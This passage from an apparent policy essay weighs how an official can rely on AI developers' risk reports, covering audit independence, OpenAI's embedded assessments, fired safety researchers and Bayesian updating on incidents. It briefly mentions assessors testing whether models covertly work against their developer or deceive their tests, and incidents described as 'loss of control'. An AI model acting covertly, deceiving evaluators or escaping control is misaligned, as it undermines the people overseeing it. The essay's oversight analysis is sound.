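Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. They expect the changes to depend on one another. Repeating readings would achieve little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Nor would it help much to assign auditors at random if the fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements.

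### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. AI differs from pollution in several ways that matter here.

A second team can check some claims in an AI risk report by repeating a measurement, just as it could measure a pollutant again with the same equipment. One such claim is the share of planted violations that monitoring software catches. If an agency secretly chose 20% of a report's measurements to repeat, and five were false, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of choosing at least one of the false ones. But the overall rating of "low" is a judgement. An evaluator who repeats the work and prefers "moderate" has not shown that the rating was false, so re-checks would do much less to deter dishonest judgements.

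Random assignment also requires many similar checkers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the trial. There are only a few evaluators of advanced AI, and their skills differ, so a random draw might send experts in the internal workings of models to review a company's security. An agency could get much of the benefit of random assignment by choosing the evaluator itself.

AI evaluators also face a different pressure. Gujarat's auditors depended on plants for their fees, whereas an AI evaluator may take no fee and still depend on the developer for access to models, records and staff. Paying such an evaluator from a common pool would not remove the fear of losing that access. To achieve the same effect as random assignment, an agency would need to guarantee access that the developer could not withdraw after an unwelcome report.

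Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. If nobody can penalise a developer for a bad report, accurate evaluation may inform the public without affecting the developer's behaviour.

### What OpenAI's assessors may see and publish

On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, matching a pledge by Anthropic. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026, on his blog thezvi) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quote many of the terms.

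| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may freely talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training based on rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
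| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

These terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks such conversations matter because employees point out what outsiders have missed. OpenAI gave a similar reason for using outsiders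 in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which says that third-party assessments help protect against blind spots.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and may ask OpenAI to confirm in writing what they learn informally. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. But Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused.

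Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would give the company less say over what assessors may investigate. (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The objection is sound, but it applies more to the evidence assessors can reach than to their conclusions. Transluce, the assessor, keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how that affected its conclusions, and it will give the unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

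Limits like these weaken a favourable report more than an unfavourable one. If an assessor with full access had a 60% chance of finding and reporting a serious fault at a company, a clean report would be 2.5 times as likely from a company without the fault as from one with it (1/0.4). If limits on access and publication cut that chance to 30%, the ratio would fall to about 1.4 (1/0.7). A report that described a serious fault would remain almost as credible, since OpenAI would have seen it before publication and had the chance to object. The official should therefore ask for the version that goes to the board's committee, particularly because the public version will leave out models that only OpenAI's staff use.

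Analysts need time as well as access. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had so much material to get through in their six days on site that, according to Mother Jones, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Anyone relying on the investigation therefore has to trust those agents too. Apollo's team has four months, which should allow them to read more of the records themselves.

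*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit. For other findings, a fixed deadline would stop the company from using repairs as a reason to delay publication indefinitely.

### Money, manpower and conflicts of interest

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but somebody else has to pay the staff. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help to start.

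Such a fund would resemble Gujarat's common pool, except that the plants had no control over that pool. If AI companies jointly governed their fund, a single company could not stop paying a critical evaluator, but all of them might prefer evaluators who were easy on the industry. The fund would be safer if a public body distributed the money.

The shortage of people may take longer to fix. In the United States, a 2002 law put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit board that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. According to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*, Miles Brundage, who led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), noted that this board alone employs about 800 people, probably more than the whole field of AI assurance. But more money and staff would not by themselves make the tests good. Huo (2026), in *This is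 how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the state of the science and evaluators' independence.

Governments have so far asked for little in return for relying on these checks. In September 2026, six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. The accord is voluntary, though, so an auditor who loses access can complain publicly but cannot use the accord to force the company to restore it.

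Public panels can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a Byline Times investigation, that a UN panel on AI has close ties to donors who helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel has assessed, and that the UN has acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties don't show that the panel reached a wrong conclusion, or which way they might bias it. A donor with money in a company gains when the panel is reassuring, but a donor who also funds work on AI safety may be more receptive to alarm. Anyone relying on the panel would want to know which members have which ties, and whether they took part in the relevant assessments.

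### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was that he had raised safety concerns.

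Balesni gave a similar account. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI said that an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in their open letter, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information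 with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI has not published evidence and said that it generally keeps employment matters private.

An outsider cannot settle this dispute, but some of the parties' statements were easier to check. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. About five weeks later, OpenAI named METR as one of its four assessors, which fit its research leaders' earlier statement about third-party assessors in general. But the three had also worried that OpenAI might retreat from its September commitment, and the access it announced was narrower than Altman had promised.

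The dismissals also affect how much an evaluator can learn from OpenAI's staff, whichever account is true. The three researchers say that their former colleagues are now afraid. If employees think that talking to METR could get them fired, an assessor can conclude less from hearing no complaints. The official could ask OpenAI to publish rules on what staff may tell assessors, and to let staff speak to the board's safety committee without their manager's permission.

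### How much one incident should change

An official who already relies on an analyst will keep receiving new evidence, most of it weaker than an experiment. Suppose she is 80% confident that the analyst's process is reliable. She thinks that a reliable process has a 5% chance each year of an incident that contradicts its analysis, and an unreliable one has a 40% chance. If an incident happens, her confidence should become

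(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.04/0.12 = 33%

If the year passes without one, it should become

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.76/0.88 = 86%

An incident is eight times as likely if the process is unreliable than if it is reliable, but a quiet year is only about 1.6 times as likely if the process is reliable than if it is not. After one incident, she would need five quiet years for her confidence to rise back above 80%.

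The change can affect her decision. Suppose the analyst puts the risk of catastrophe from a model at 0.5%, and the official would put it at 10% if the process were unreliable. If she is 80% confident that the process is reliable, her overall estimate is 2.4%. In the earlier example, outside tests were worthwhile above 1% and a halt needed 5%, so this estimate would justify only the tests. The incident raises her estimate to 6.8%, enough for a halt. A quiet year instead lowers it from 2.4% to only 1.8%, so she should still order the tests.

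Her figures assume that she hears about every incident, but whether she does depends on who looks for them. Suppose a reliable developer finds and publishes 90% of its incidents and an unreliable one only 10%. The chance that the official reads about an incident from the developer itself is then 4.5% if the developer is reliable and 4% if it isn't. Such a disclosure should raise her confidence slightly, to 82%, because it is evidence that the developer looks for incidents. But if outsiders discover an incident that the developer missed or hid, her confidence should fall to about 5%, assuming they are equally likely to discover such an incident at either kind of developer. Anthropic's fourth breach falls between these cases, since the company found it only while collecting transcripts for METR.

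Counting incidents can also mislead when several share a cause. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the official treated all 80 as independent, she would calculate that there was practically no chance OpenAI's process was reliable. But many of them may share a cause, such as one gap in the monitoring, and incidents with the same cause should count as little more than one. Even two incidents with unrelated causes would lower her confidence from 80% to about 6%. She would learn more from knowing the causes and how many times models ran without an incident than from the total.

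The same method works for people who warn of danger. Suppose a safety group gives a 60% chance of a serious incident in the next year, a sceptic gives 10%, and the official initially thinks each equally likely to be right. A year without a serious incident should lower her confidence in the group's view from 50% to 31%, and an incident should raise it to 86%. She can update this way only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as serious.

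### Deciding in advance when to reconsider

The official will find it easier to revise her reliance on an analysis fairly if she writes down at the start what would change her mind. Otherwise a developer can explain away each incident as outside the scope of its report, and a critic can treat any mishap as proof that the report was wrong.

A developer could state predictions alongside its rating. For example, it might give a 90% chance that its monitoring will catch at least 95 of 100 violations that an outside team plants over the next six months. The result would test a safeguard that the rating depends on, though it would not show whether the risk of catastrophe is low. A developer that makes 20 such predictions at 90% and gets only 12 right is badly overconfident, even if it has an excuse for each failure.

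Reliance should also end on a fixed date unless somebody renews it. The official might rely on Anthropic's August rating for six months of Opus 5.5 sales, then require the company to show that its argument still holds. Without an expiry date, an old analysis can remain in force because nobody has time to replace it, even after the model gains new tools, more users or access to more sensitive systems.

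Some events should trigger a review sooner.

| Event | What the official should reconsider |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a more capable model based on the same argument | Whether the old tests still apply |
| Monitoring misses more planted violations than the developer predicted | The claim that safeguards would prevent harm |
| The developer changes a danger threshold | Whether the model would have crossed the old one |
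| The developer refuses an evaluator's request for access | How much weight to give the evaluator's favourable findings |
| A safety employee publicly disputes a claim | That claim, and whether other staff can speak freely |
| Reported incidents fall | Whether the developer ran fewer tests or searched less |

A review can end without a restriction, for example if the official finds that the incident affected only one claim or that an independent safeguard worked.

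The official can learn more from reviewers if they publish their disagreements. When seven reviewers sign a single conclusion, readers can't tell whether all seven were sure of it or three gave way to finish the document. The 1978 review of the Rasmussen report printed one member's doubt in a footnote, and an AI review could do the same. It could also record each reviewer's view before discussion, so that she can see who changed their mind and why.

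A red team can test the analysis as well as the model. An agency could secretly insert ten errors into a copy of the risk report and give it to reviewers. Suppose they find six of these, along with three real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the report originally contained about five (3/0.6), and about two remain. Real errors are often harder to find because nobody designed them to be discovered, so the true number is probably higher. The agency could test an alarming analysis the same way.

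The official can rely on weaker analyses when a decision is easy to reverse. She can let a company sell access to a model on its own servers for three months, since the company could withdraw it if a test went badly. She can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so she needs much stronger evidence before permitting the company to publish its files. A restriction can also become hard to reverse, for example if the company breaks up the team that built the product. In either case, she should check that reversal would work in practice, including by finding out who has the authority to order it and how quickly they could act.

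### The cost of distrusting too readily

If the official permanently abandons any analyst after one contradicting incident, she will lose many good ones. With the rates used above, a reliable analyst has a 40% chance of at least one such incident in ten years (1 − 0.95^10). If she waits for a second incident, she will wrongly abandon only about 9% of reliable analysts over the same period. But it will take her five years on average to abandon an unreliable one, instead of two and a half, and that may be too long when a catastrophe is possible.

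She can avoid much of this trade-off by suspending her reliance on the analyst after the first incident while somebody runs an outside test. The analyst can then regain her trust by passing the test, without waiting for five years to go by without another incident.

Harsh reactions to disclosure would also reduce what the official learns. Anthropic disclosed its missed breach and let METR read internal documents. If every admission led to a lasting penalty, companies would have a reason to search less carefully and refuse access. The official can impose a much heavier penalty for a hidden incident than for one reported promptly, and still require the company to fix the fault in both cases.

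The same applies to the embedded assessments at OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes them as valuable work by credible organisations but says they do not meet Altman's commitment. An official could use any faults the assessors report, give limited weight to a finding of no faults, and ask for wider access before the more complete assessment that Transluce and OpenAI plan for early 2027. If she dismissed the pilot as worthless because OpenAI controls much of the access, she would lose information about its models that she cannot get elsewhere.
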